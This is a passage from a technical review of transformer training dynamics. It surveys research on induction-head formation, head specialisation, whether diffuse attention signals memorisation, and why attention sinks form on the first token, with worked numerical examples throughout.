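This early connection also helps explain how a circuit with two interdependent parts can form. An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has written something. But a previous-token head is already useful for the common sequences the model was learning in LM2, so it could begin to form for that reason and become part of the induction circuit later. This explanation fits the order of events, but no experiment here tests it.

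The LLC, the estimate of the model's complexity, fell during LM3 even though the model was acquiring new structure. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads might have caused the drop, but they do not settle the question.

### Why heads start out alike

A model has many heads that could become previous-token heads, and nothing assigns them different roles in advance. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studied how heads come to differ when a model has several patterns to learn.

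In one artificial task, the next token depends on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The nearest group influences the next token most and the farthest group least. The model has three attention heads, so the natural solution gives each head one group. At the start, all three heads attended uniformly. By step 60, all of them attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group while the other two stayed on the nearest, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

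Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later phase cooperative, although in the early phase the heads are really duplicating one another. A simplified version of the task shows why. Let G be the target, P the sum of what all the heads currently contribute, s_k the attention pattern of head k, and V_k its value matrix. Training then changes the value matrix at the rate

dV_k/dt = (G − P) s_k

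The bracketed term is the model's remaining error, which is the same for every head. The patterns s_k are also almost identical at the start, so all the heads receive almost the same update. The strongest pattern makes up the largest part of the error, and all the heads move towards it. With three heads, each ends up supplying a third of the required output.

At that point, the position the three heads attend to no longer contributes to the error. A head that attends only to that position gets no gradient, so learning stalls. Learning resumes when one head has a little attention on the next most important position, which still contributes to the error. As this head shifts its attention there, the other two each increase their share of the old pattern from a third to a half. While the shifting head still attends partly to the old position, its changing value matrix adds unwanted output from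 that position, and the other two heads learn to cancel it.

Yüksel and colleagues proved that heads converge on the strongest pattern if they start exactly equal and lean at least slightly towards it. They also proved that if the heads initially differ by a small amount ε, their distance from the shared path is at most ε·e^(ct) for a time, where c is a constant that depends on the task. With ε = 0.0001, they stay within 0.01 of that path until at least t = 4.6/c. These small initial differences eventually allow the heads to separate. Consistent with this, when the heads started out identical in an experiment with the actual transformer, the model learned one pattern and stopped.

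These proofs apply to a regression problem with independent inputs, one position per pattern, and attention that depends only on position. The proof that a departing head settles on the next pattern also assumes that the remaining heads adjust much faster than the departing head, and that the departing head doesn't return to its old pattern. The researchers measured the sequence of stages in the transformer, and still found it when they changed the optimiser, the order of importance and the number of heads.

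In experiments, models trained on smaller datasets went through fewer stages before their performance on new data stopped improving. With 600 training sequences, the model attended to the two most important groups but barely to the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. The number of stages also depended on how much the groups differed in importance. When all three were equally important, the model learned one and then the other two together.

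### When a redundant head does harm

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found a similar progression in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a short sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and the task is to output that vector. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, and the mixture changes from one sequence to the next. The model averages the outputs of its heads.

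When the vectors have very many dimensions, a few numbers are enough to describe training, mainly how well each head aligns with each hidden direction. All the heads first align with the average signal, which takes a fixed amount of time. They separate later, after a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the average direction at about time 1 and separated at about time 10. They then learned the remaining directions in order, starting with the one along which the signal varied most.

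Sagitova and colleagues proved the reduction to a few numbers and the existence of both phases. Their proof for the later phase assumes that the average signal and the initial weights are small. For the order of learning, their calculation covers the beginning of the separation, and they rely on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions for the rest. They conjecture that the separation becomes perfectly sharp as D grows.

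Their model also shows how a surplus head can increase the error. Suppose there are five vectors and two heads, and one head puts all its attention on the right vector while the other attends uniformly. Averaging the two heads gives the right vector a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The squared error in the weights is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20, whereas the good head alone would have an error of zero. Softmax makes the surplus head's weights add up to one, so the head always contributes to the average.

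A fixed weight on each head's output doesn't solve this when the signal can point in opposite directions, because a head that is useful for one sequence is useless for another. Sagitova and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax cannot eliminate the error in such cases, with or without fixed weights. A variant called softmax-1, which lets a head's weights add up to less than one, can bring the error close to zero when the signal is strong.

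Sagitova and colleagues contrast their result with models of in-context regression, where surplus heads are harmless in the limit. Their own model lacks the output matrices and later layers that a language model could use to filter out noise. Training therefore favours silencing a redundant head only if the head's output does harm that the rest of the model cannot correct.

### Each kind of head has its own complexity curve

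To see when heads in a language model become different, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimated the LLC of one head at a time by perturbing only that head's weights. A head has a high LLC if its weights must be specified precisely to keep the loss low.

The paper used the same two-layer architecture and training data as Hoogland and colleagues. The heads' curves looked similar early in training and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone recovered the groups the researchers had found by examining the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low values, and heads that had memorised many multigrams ended with high ones. A rule that works for every token takes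 less information to specify than a long list of sequences.

The agreement is a little less impressive because "multigram head" was the label for every head that fitted none of the other types. Nobody knows the true LLC of a head in such a model, so the researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

Heads of the same type can also specialise in different ways. The two induction heads ended training with nearly equal complexity on the full training data, but one had clearly higher complexity on computer code. Ablating that head most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with its higher complexity on code. The two heads also acquired their in-context learning at different times, so induction heads formed in at least two separate events in this model.

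### Two heads that learn to sort a list

In a model that sorts numbers, researchers can see exactly what each head takes over. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer attention-only model with two heads on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model sees the unsorted list, then a separator, and must produce the sorted list one number at a time. If the list contains 8, 3 and 5 and the model has just produced 3, a head needs to attend to 5, the smallest number above 3, and copy it.

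The model learned to sort within about the first hundred steps. At this stage, both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges, and the LLC was at its highest. The heads then split the vocabulary, so that each copied numbers from its own ranges. As the overlap shrank, the loss fell further and the LLC went down. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the divided solution is simpler than the one with overlapping ranges.

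The LLC also fell when the model was trained without weight decay, although the heads then divided the work less cleanly. So the model did not need explicit pressure towards small weights to simplify. But the LLC also fell slightly in a model with a single head, so the division of work between heads can't explain the whole drop.

The weaker head developed differently depending on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. In the original data, the average gap was 4.7, and both heads kept part of the vocabulary. When Urdshals and Urdshals favoured lists with closer numbers, lowering the average gap to 2.2, the heads began to split the vocabulary as before. Then one head's share shrank to almost nothing, and that head took on a new role called copy suppression. It attended to the same numbers as the other head but lowered their logits, across the whole vocabulary.

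Ablating the copy-suppression head at the end of training left the model's accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss. The head is no longer needed for accuracy, but it can be considered repurposed because it makes small corrections that lower the loss by making the model more confident in its correct answers. On data where the gaps varied even less, weight decay shrank the weaker head's circuits until they were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the other head, which then did the sorting alone.

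When Urdshals and Urdshals took a model that had split the vocabulary and continued training it on the closely spaced lists, it moved to copy suppression. A model with copy suppression did not go back to splitting the vocabulary when they trained it on the original lists. They suggest that the copy suppression solution is harder to leave because it has a much lower LLC and so occupies a broader region of low loss. Another possible reason is that a head's share of the vocabulary can shrink gradually to nothing, but they found no equally smooth route back.

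## When does attention become uniform or diffuse, and is that a sign of memorising?

Attention heads begin with uniform attention. Most narrow during training, but some stay diffuse and others spread out again after narrowing. One proposed explanation is that the model is memorising. If it only has to recall what followed each training text, a head may not need to attend to any particular token. If this explanation is right, measuring attention entropy would be an easy way to test for memorisation.

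### What a flat pattern can mean

A head may simply be untrained. Its weights are still small, so its scores are nearly equal and ablating it changes almost nothing.

A head can also have learned to average. Its scores are just as equal, but its output is large and later layers depend on it. Mean ablation may understate such a head's importance, because an average over hundreds of tokens varies less between texts than a copy of a single token.

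A diffuse head may instead have lost a narrow focus it had earlier in training. Only earlier checkpoints can show this, since the final pattern looks the same either way.

High entropy does not indicate that a head is idle. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) masked groups of heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and tested it on five tasks. Masking the high-entropy heads lowered scores the most on almost all the tasks, especially reasoning. This may be partly because the low-entropy group contains attention-sink heads, which add little to the residual stream.

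### Memorising from an average

Suppose a model has to memorise an arbitrary continuation for each of three pairs: "salt lamp", "salt river" and "lamp river". Let the embeddings be (1, 0, 0) for "salt", (0, 1, 0) for "lamp" and (0, 0, 1) for "river". A uniform head that copies embeddings unchanged outputs their mean:

| Pair | Output of the uniform head |
| --- | --- |
| salt lamp | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
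| salt river | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| lamp river | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The means differ, so an MLP can use each one as a lookup key. A neuron that adds the first two entries, subtracts 0.75 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 0.25 for "salt lamp" and zero for the other pairs. The MLP's output weights can turn that 0.25 into a high logit for the memorised continuation. With one neuron per pair, the model can store the whole table without the head attending to one token more than another.

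The average loses token order, because "lamp salt" also gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the two orders are equally common and have different continuations, the best prediction from the mean alone is 50% for each continuation, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Adding positional embeddings to the tokens doesn't help, since the mean contains the same two positional vectors in either order.

Real transformers can recover some of this word-order information. The MLP also receives the current token through the residual stream, so it can distinguish "salt lamp" from "lamp salt", but not "salt lamp river" from "lamp salt river", which end in the same token. Slightly uneven attention can also preserve order. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first and second tokens, "salt lamp" gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) and "lamp salt" gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), which a sufficiently steep MLP can distinguish.

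The best theoretical argument for the claim comes from *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026). They analysed a one-layer model in which the MLP receives only the head's output. Changing one input token can change that output by at most an amount proportional to the attention on the token. Under uniform attention over 100 tokens, each token gets 1%, so the MLP may have to be 50 times as steep to react to one token as it would if that token got half the attention. An MLP with large weights can be that steep. Based on earlier work, Hidajat and colleagues assume that a model that generalises has a less steep MLP, and they prove that its head must then put some minimum weight on every informative token. In their model, memorising is therefore possible with attention that is too flat for generalising.

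### Memorising without an MLP

In these examples the MLP does the memorising, and uniform attention is not enough without it. Suppose that "red fox" and "blue jay" should lead to X, while "red jay" and "blue fox" should lead to Y. With uniform attention and no MLP, each word adds a fixed amount to X's score minus Y's. The total difference for the first two pairs must then equal the total for the other two, because both totals include each of the four words once. But the first total has to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of parameters works. Selective attention avoids this problem because the attention weight on "red" can depend on which word comes next.

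In an informal experiment, small attention-only transformers with one layer and three heads had to memorise an arbitrary continuation for each of the 25 possible pairs of tokens from a five-token vocabulary. The regions in which a model predicted each token had intricate boundaries, which came mainly from the attention patterns, so the patterns were far from uniform.

The accuracies of the individual heads did not add up as they would if each head stored its own share of the pairs, which is what the researchers had hoped to find. When they varied how much each head contributed, the results changed with the random seed. Some outputs depended mostly on one head, others depended on two while the third was useless, and some showed no visible pattern. Training the heads one after another, with the earlier ones frozen, gave worse results than training them together. The researchers could not describe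 an algorithm for what the models did. These models are tiny, but they are a counterexample to the idea that memorising always goes with diffuse attention.

### Focus and dilution

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a head whose attention narrows, spreads out and then narrows again. Their transformer has one layer and one head, with no MLP, positional information or residual connection. It averages the context embeddings, weighted by attention, and an output matrix turns the average into logits.

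The training data come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability λ, the next token repeats the current token. Otherwise, the chain draws it from a fixed distribution π, in which one token is common and the others are about equally rare. If λ = 0.8 and the common token makes up 75% of the text, it follows itself with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95% and follows any other token with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. The model has no direct path, so it can use the current token only through the head.

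Chen and colleagues divide training into four stages.

**Condensation.** The embeddings and the output matrix grow first. The embeddings all point in one direction, and each one's length is proportional to its token's frequency. The query and key matrices hardly change at first, as in the theory of Im and colleagues. Attention is uniform, so in a long text the average is the same whatever the current token is, and the model predicts the common token with 75% probability everywhere.

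**Focus.** The model is now at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but decreases in some directions. The query and key matrices grow exponentially along one of these directions. They respond only to the one direction that the embeddings share, so the score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, and every token attends more to more frequent tokens.

Suppose four tokens have frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, and each score is 10 times the product of the two tokens' embedding lengths, which at first equal their frequencies. The most common token fills 75% of the positions, so it would get 75% of the weight even if attention were uniform. With these scores, it gets 90% of the second most common token's attention and 99.6% of its own.

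**Dilution.** The growing attention now changes the embeddings. If γ₁ is the embedding length of the common token, γᵣ that of each rare token, and d the number of tokens, then near the saddle point

(1 − π₁)γ₁ − (d − 1)π₁γᵣ ∝ e^(ct)

for some positive constant c. The left side is zero when the lengths are exactly proportional to the frequencies, and any departure from that grows exponentially. The common and rare embeddings must therefore move in opposite directions, which Chen and colleagues call mass redistribution. In their experiments the rare embeddings shrank. Shorter embeddings give smaller scores, so the rare tokens' attention drifts back towards uniform. In the illustration, suppose the second token's length falls from 0.19 to 0.05 while the common token's rises to 0.85. The second token's attention to the common one then drops from 90% to about 82%.

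The common token, meanwhile, keeps attending to itself. This difference between the rows probably lowers the loss, since the common token is very likely to follow itself and unlikely to follow any other token.

If all the rare tokens were equally frequent, training would stall here, because nothing would separate them. A small difference δ in their frequencies creates an escape direction with a growth rate proportional to δ, and the embeddings then spread into a second dimension. Chen and colleagues derived this step for three tokens. They hypothesise that the model has by then finished with the most common token and that the cycle repeats for the next one.

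To check these stages, they trained the model on 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a four-token chain. Between steps 350 and 550, every token's attention to the most common token increased together. After that, the most common token attended increasingly to itself, while the others attended to it less. The embedding lengths later rose and fell again as the model learned the second token. The paper's main text and appendix give different token frequencies for this experiment, so anyone repeating it would have to guess which produced the plots.

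Chen and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on WikiText and TinyStories. For one WikiText input that ended in "continue", the attention from that token was diffuse at first, then moved to whitespace, became diffuse again, and settled on "continue". Attention went through similar stages for a TinyStories input. This evidence covers only a few selected tokens. The embeddings of even the most frequent tokens sometimes shrank, which they attribute to variation between batches.

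Attention loses its focus during the dilution stage, but the model isn't memorising examples while this happens. The Markov sequences follow a simple rule, and the model goes through the real text only once. It ends up with roughly a bigram table, and its attention is diffuse for a while between learning about one token and learning about the next.

It is also unclear whether ordinary transformers go through this cycle. Their direct path supplies bigram statistics without any attention, so attending to the current token is less useful. Chen and colleagues leave multiple layers, multiple heads and layer normalisation to future work. Some support comes from *JoMA*, which also predicted that attention narrows and then spreads in a model with a residual connection and an MLP, although through a different mechanism.

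### Averaging as a way to count

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task where memorising doesn't help. Each training sequence contained two or three different symbols and came from its own Markov chain with random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

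At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. They then began to predict each symbol in proportion to how often it had appeared in the current sequence. A uniform head can do this by itself. In the sequence A B A A C A, it gives A a total weight of 4/6 and B and C 1/6 each, and these weights can serve as the prediction.

After a plateau, the models quickly switched to a better strategy, counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. By then the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to every position right after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Edelman and colleagues call the second component a statistical induction head.

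A statistical induction head is selective even though its entropy is high. If 33 out of 100 positions match and the head splits its attention equally among them, its entropy is ln 33, or 3.5 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for uniform attention over all 100. Classifying heads by entropy alone would therefore group this one with heads that do not discriminate between positions.

Counting symbols helped the models early in training, but it seems to have delayed their learning of a better strategy. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that symbol counts carried no information, the models learned the better strategy faster, even as measured on the original kind of data. Their explanation is that learning the simple strategy interferes with learning the correct one.

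### Constant attention in a model that generalises

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a stronger counterexample in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. In one version, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only average the two numbers. The model still learned to add modulo 59, including pairs it had not seen in training.

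A clock face with the numbers 0 to 11, spaced 30° apart, shows how this can work. The number 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint lies towards 120°. 0 and 8 also add up to 8, and their midpoint lies towards 300°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on this line, so the MLP only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like slices.

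Averaging also loses information here, though not about order, which doesn't affect a sum. On the clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause the same problem. The trained model avoided this problem by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. Accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

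Zhong and colleagues then blended constant attention with learned attention in different proportions. Models with little learned attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, while those with more tended to use another called Clock, which relies on attention to multiply features of the two numbers. Wider models needed a larger share of learned attention to use Clock. The comparison included only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so in this comparison the flatness of attention affected which general solution a model found, not whether it found one. Because they imposed the constant attention themselves, the experiment doesn't show that training would flatten a head that was free to learn.

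The constant-attention model had three extra circles that worked best for the pairs on which the main three were weak. By the end of training, these extra circles did not contribute significantly to the predictions and reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later pruned their influence but left them visible in the embeddings.

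### Attention during the memorising phase

Grokking is the obvious place to test the claim, because a model that groks fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer trains on 30% of all sums modulo 113, about 3,800 pairs, and is tested on the rest. Someone could record attention entropy in this set-up before, during and after the memorising phase. Few measurements of this kind have been published, and the closest ones are of something else.

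Hidajat and colleagues tracked attention through grokking on the same sums. Each input has five tokens: a start marker, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign. The ideal attention pattern at the equals sign puts half the weight on each number. They measured how far the actual pattern was from this ideal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln(0.5 / actual weight) over the two numbers and is zero when the patterns match. Test accuracy stayed near chance until the divergence had become small.

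This doesn't show that attention was diffuse beforehand, because a sharply focused head can be as far from the ideal pattern as a uniform one. Uniform attention over the five tokens has a divergence of 0.92 and an entropy of 1.61 nats. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the first number, 4.4% on the second and the rest evenly on the other tokens has the same divergence, but an entropy of only about 0.45 nats.

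Hidajat and colleagues also measured the gradient reaching the attention weights, which fell by orders of magnitude once the MLP had fitted the training data. They proved an upper limit on this gradient that is proportional to the square root of the loss. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.0001, the limit falls a hundredfold, provided the MLP gets no steeper. Memorising therefore stops attention from learning, and a head that was still nearly uniform at that point would stay that way.

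Weight decay could then flatten a head further by shrinking W_Q and W_K. If both fall to half their size, the scores fall to a quarter. In the eight-token example from the beginning, a score advantage of 4.5 gave one position 93% of the attention. A quarter of that advantage would give it about 31%. This is the most plausible way for memorising to spread attention out, but it is an inference from how weight decay works, and confirming it would take an experiment that tracks attention entropy.

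Another experiment by Hidajat and colleagues counts against using attention to diagnose memorising. They imposed the ideal attention pattern but did not control the size of the MLP's weights, and the model improved on new data without fully generalising. So a model can have the right attention pattern and still rely partly on memorising. The ideal pattern for this task also splits attention evenly between two numbers, which is another reason not to treat evenly spread attention as a sign of memorising.

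Two other studies of grokking use similar words for different quantities. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measured the entropy of a model's internal representations, not of its attention weights. This entropy was high while the model memorised, in roughly the first 200 steps, and fell before the model generalised at about step 14,000. According to *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), a model relied on a scattered set of attention heads while memorising, but each of those heads could still attend to a single token.

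### Attention entropy in language models

Direct measurements in language models show attention becoming narrower on average during training. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured attention entropy in OLMo 1B on 2,000 texts from the first batch of its training data. The entropy fell throughout training, steeply at first and then gradually. The model had already seen these texts and may have memorised some of them, but its attention on them didn't spread out.

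*S³* (2026) measured entropy in Pythia-1.4B on ten passages of mathematical reasoning written by a much newer model, which Pythia cannot have seen in training. The entire drop in entropy came within about the first 2% of training steps, and the curve was nearly flat after that. The two studies disagree about whether entropy keeps falling later in training, which could be because they used different models or different texts.

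Kim and colleagues interpret the fall in entropy as the model learning to focus on the tokens that matter in context. That may partly explain it, but entropy would also fall if attention shifted to the first token.

Individual heads can also develop differently from the average. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) examined heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the heads with sharper attention, a measure of how strongly the scores favour some positions kept growing late in training. It grew roughly as the cube root of a measure of training time, so it doubled when that time increased eightfold. In the more diffuse heads, it grew more slowly or levelled off. Some heads therefore stay diffuse while attention becomes sharper on average, which is different from sharpening and then becoming diffuse again.

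The claim that diffuse attention is a sign of memorising holds best for models in which an MLP can use an average of a short input, because such a model can memorise without selective attention. Even in these models, the evidence better fits a head that stops learning than one that spreads its attention because the model is memorising. The claim can be false for attention-only models, and in language models the overall trend contradicts it. A diffuse head in a fully trained model could be counting tokens, adding numbers or doing nothing, and we can't tell which from its entropy.

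## Why do many heads end up looking at the first token?

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even at positions where it has nothing useful to contribute. If it attended uniformly, it would add an average of the whole text to the residual stream. In most trained language models, such heads instead put much of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. The sink has a small value vector, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

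In the eight-word example, suppose a head would add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream if it attended fully to an ordinary word, and one of length 0.05 if it attended fully to the first word. A head that puts 93% of its attention on the first word and 1% on each of the others adds a vector of length at most 0.93 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.01, or about 0.12. If the 93% were on "door" instead, the length would be at least 0.87, so the sink greatly reduces how much the head adds.

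The first token needs a larger score advantage to get the same share of attention in a longer text. To get 93%, it must score about 4.5 higher than each of the other tokens in a text of eight tokens, and about 10.2 higher in a text of 2,048.

### What makes the first token a good sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured sinks in existing models and trained small models of their own. They count a head as a sink head if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. Over 90% of the heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are sink heads, and even the 14-million-parameter Pythia model has some.

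Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its internal state doesn't depend on the text that follows. In Llama 3 8B, this state becomes very large in a few dimensions after the first layers. These dimensions still dominate after the normalisation step before each attention layer, and the resulting key points in much the same direction as most queries. This alignment gives the key a high attention score even though it is short. For example, if a query has length 10, a key of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a dot product of 18, while a key of length 10 with a similarity of 0.05 gives 5.

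The meaning of the first token hardly matters, since most heads in these models were still sink heads when Gu and colleagues used random tokens as input. When the input was a single repeated token, the Llama and Mistral models had no sink heads. These models encode position only as the distance between tokens, so the first copy had the same internal state as all the others.

To test whether the target has to be harmless, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with an extra position in every attention layer. This position had a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads used it as a sink, and none used the first token. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. The two models had almost the same loss, 3.72 and 3.73.

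They then gave the extra position a fixed, nonzero value vector. When that vector had length 20, only 1.5% of heads still used the position as a sink, while 26% had gone back to the first token. The extra position was equally easy to find in both versions, so this is good evidence that heads settle on a target because it adds little to their output.

### How a sink and its small value vector develop together

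In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer, with one head and an MLP, on a task that needs the head only some of the time. Each sequence starts with a special marker. Most tokens then follow a fixed table of bigram probabilities, but a token that comes right after one of three trigger tokens repeats the token before the trigger. If "t" is a trigger, the text "a t" continues with "a".

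The MLP learned the bigram table and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the previous token at triggers and mostly to the start marker at all other positions. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but left the bigram predictions unaffected. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

A simplified version of their model shows how the sink forms. At a position without a trigger, the model's logits are

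logits = ln p + (e^α β + c) / (e^α + M)

The first term is the correct prediction, which the MLP already supplies. The second is the head's contribution, which here only interferes with that prediction. α is the attention score of the start marker, and β is its value vector. The other M tokens have scores of zero, and c is the sum of their value vectors.

If β is zero, raising α shrinks the interference. With 100 other tokens, raising α from 0 to 7 reduces it by a factor of about 12, from c/101 to about c/1,197. As attention on the marker grows, any error in β matters more, so training pushes β towards a small vector that raises all logits equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. A smaller β in turn makes it safer to attend to the marker, a cycle that Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement.

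They proved that when β is small and constant, α grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. Training for 100 times as long therefore raises the score by about 2.3. The gain from each increase shrinks but never reaches zero. The actual transformer did both parts of the task almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, yet its attention to the marker kept rising and the marker's value vector kept shrinking.

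The theory also allows solutions without a strong sink, in which β cancels what the other tokens add. These solutions work only because the theory assumes that every text has the same token counts. In real texts the counts vary, so a fixed β couldn't cancel the other tokens' contribution in every text, and the transformers that Guo and colleagues trained did develop strong sinks.

A similar process occurred in OLMo 7B. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to over 90%, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These measurements used a single prompt of two short sentences, in which the first token and the full stop were both sinks.

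### When sinks appear during training

In Gu and colleagues' small models, sink heads appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens, and became more common as training continued. They appeared later and were less pronounced when the learning rate was lower, and they didn't appear when there was too little training data.

Weight decay encourages sinks up to a point, but they also form without it. About 15% of heads were sink heads with no weight decay, 18% at a common setting of 0.1, and 41% at 0.5. At 5.0, the model learned poorly and had almost no sink heads. Sinks are therefore not just a by-product of weight decay shrinking the weights of heads that are no longer useful.

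Xu followed sinks for much longer in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using up to ten checkpoints per model. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, in which a pair of tokens A B appeared once and A appeared again later. Xu assigned each head to the kind of target with the highest selectivity score (attention on the target divided by a baseline), if that score was at least 30. The table gives the share of heads assigned to the first token.

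| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 billion | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | – | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| About 80 billion | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264–300 billion | 57.8% | 70.3% | – |
| 419 billion | – | – | 50.8% |
| 1.4–1.7 trillion | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| End of training (3.0 and 5.1 trillion) | – | 80.9% | 75.8% |

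Heads joined the sink class throughout Pythia's training, which ended at 300 billion tokens. None left it in any of the three models, even when Xu changed the threshold. Some of the heads that joined had been induction heads.

These shares include heads with fairly weak sinks. In a 256-token sequence, a head reaches a score of 30 with about 11% of its attention on the first token, below the 30% that Gu and colleagues require. A head could meet Xu's criterion and still draw most of its output from other tokens.

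Xu describes the rise in OLMo, from 7.4% to 70.3%, as a sharp phase transition, and the rises in the other two models as gradual. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, and a steady increase between them would give the same two measurements. Xu also attributes the smoother curve in OLMoE to its architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. The study has only one training run per model, so the difference could equally be due to chance.

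In OLMo and OLMoE, sinks became widespread long after induction heads had formed. OLMo had at least three clear induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and half of its heads were sink heads by 264 billion, 11.5 times as many tokens. OLMoE reached the same two points by 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold gap. The size of the gap depends on the 50% threshold, however. At least 10% of OLMoE's heads were sink heads by 41 billion tokens, only about twice the count by which its induction heads had formed. In Pythia, induction heads and the first sinks both appeared between the checkpoints at 1 and 6 billion tokens, so their order is unknown.

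### Where in the network sinks form

Xu concludes that sinks start in the middle of the network and spread outwards. In Pythia, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, the first sinks appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. In OLMoE, they appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 had none until about halfway through training. Xu found no sink heads in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any checkpoint. OLMo fits this pattern less well, because at 117 billion tokens all 19 of its sink heads were in layers 3 to 5, in the lower half of the network.

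Xu seems to overstate the case in calling the absence of sinks in the first two layers an architectural property. Guo and colleagues' one-layer transformer formed a sink, and Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured high attention to the first token in early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Both models have a dedicated start marker, which a head can recognise from its embedding. Xu's sequences, by contrast, consist of random tokens. In a model that encodes only relative positions, as these three do, a layer-0 head can't distinguish an ordinary token in first place from the same token elsewhere, because no earlier layer has marked it.

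*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing the start marker from Llama and Mistral models affected the sink only in the shallowest layers, so the deeper layers must be able to identify the first position without the marker. The explanation is less satisfying for layer 1, which could already use information from layer 0. A start marker also doesn't guarantee early sinks. Xu cites an earlier report that Llama 2 7B, which has a marker, showed no sinks in its first two layers.

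### Are sink heads idle?

Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Removing a head that attended strongly to the start of the text barely changed accuracy. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

They then pruned many of the strongest sink heads at once by zeroing their output weights, without further training. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3 4B. At 25%, it fell from 67.3% to 63.1% in Llama 3.1 8B.

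Other measurements show larger losses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that a model solves by writing out its working, accuracy at the 12.5% ratio fell from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma 3 4B, and from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3 4B. In Llama 3.1 8B at 25%, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 1 nat per token. Pruning methods that choose components by the size of their weights or activations did even more damage on GSM8K. Removing sink heads thus does less harm than these alternatives, but the heads as a group still contribute to the model's performance.

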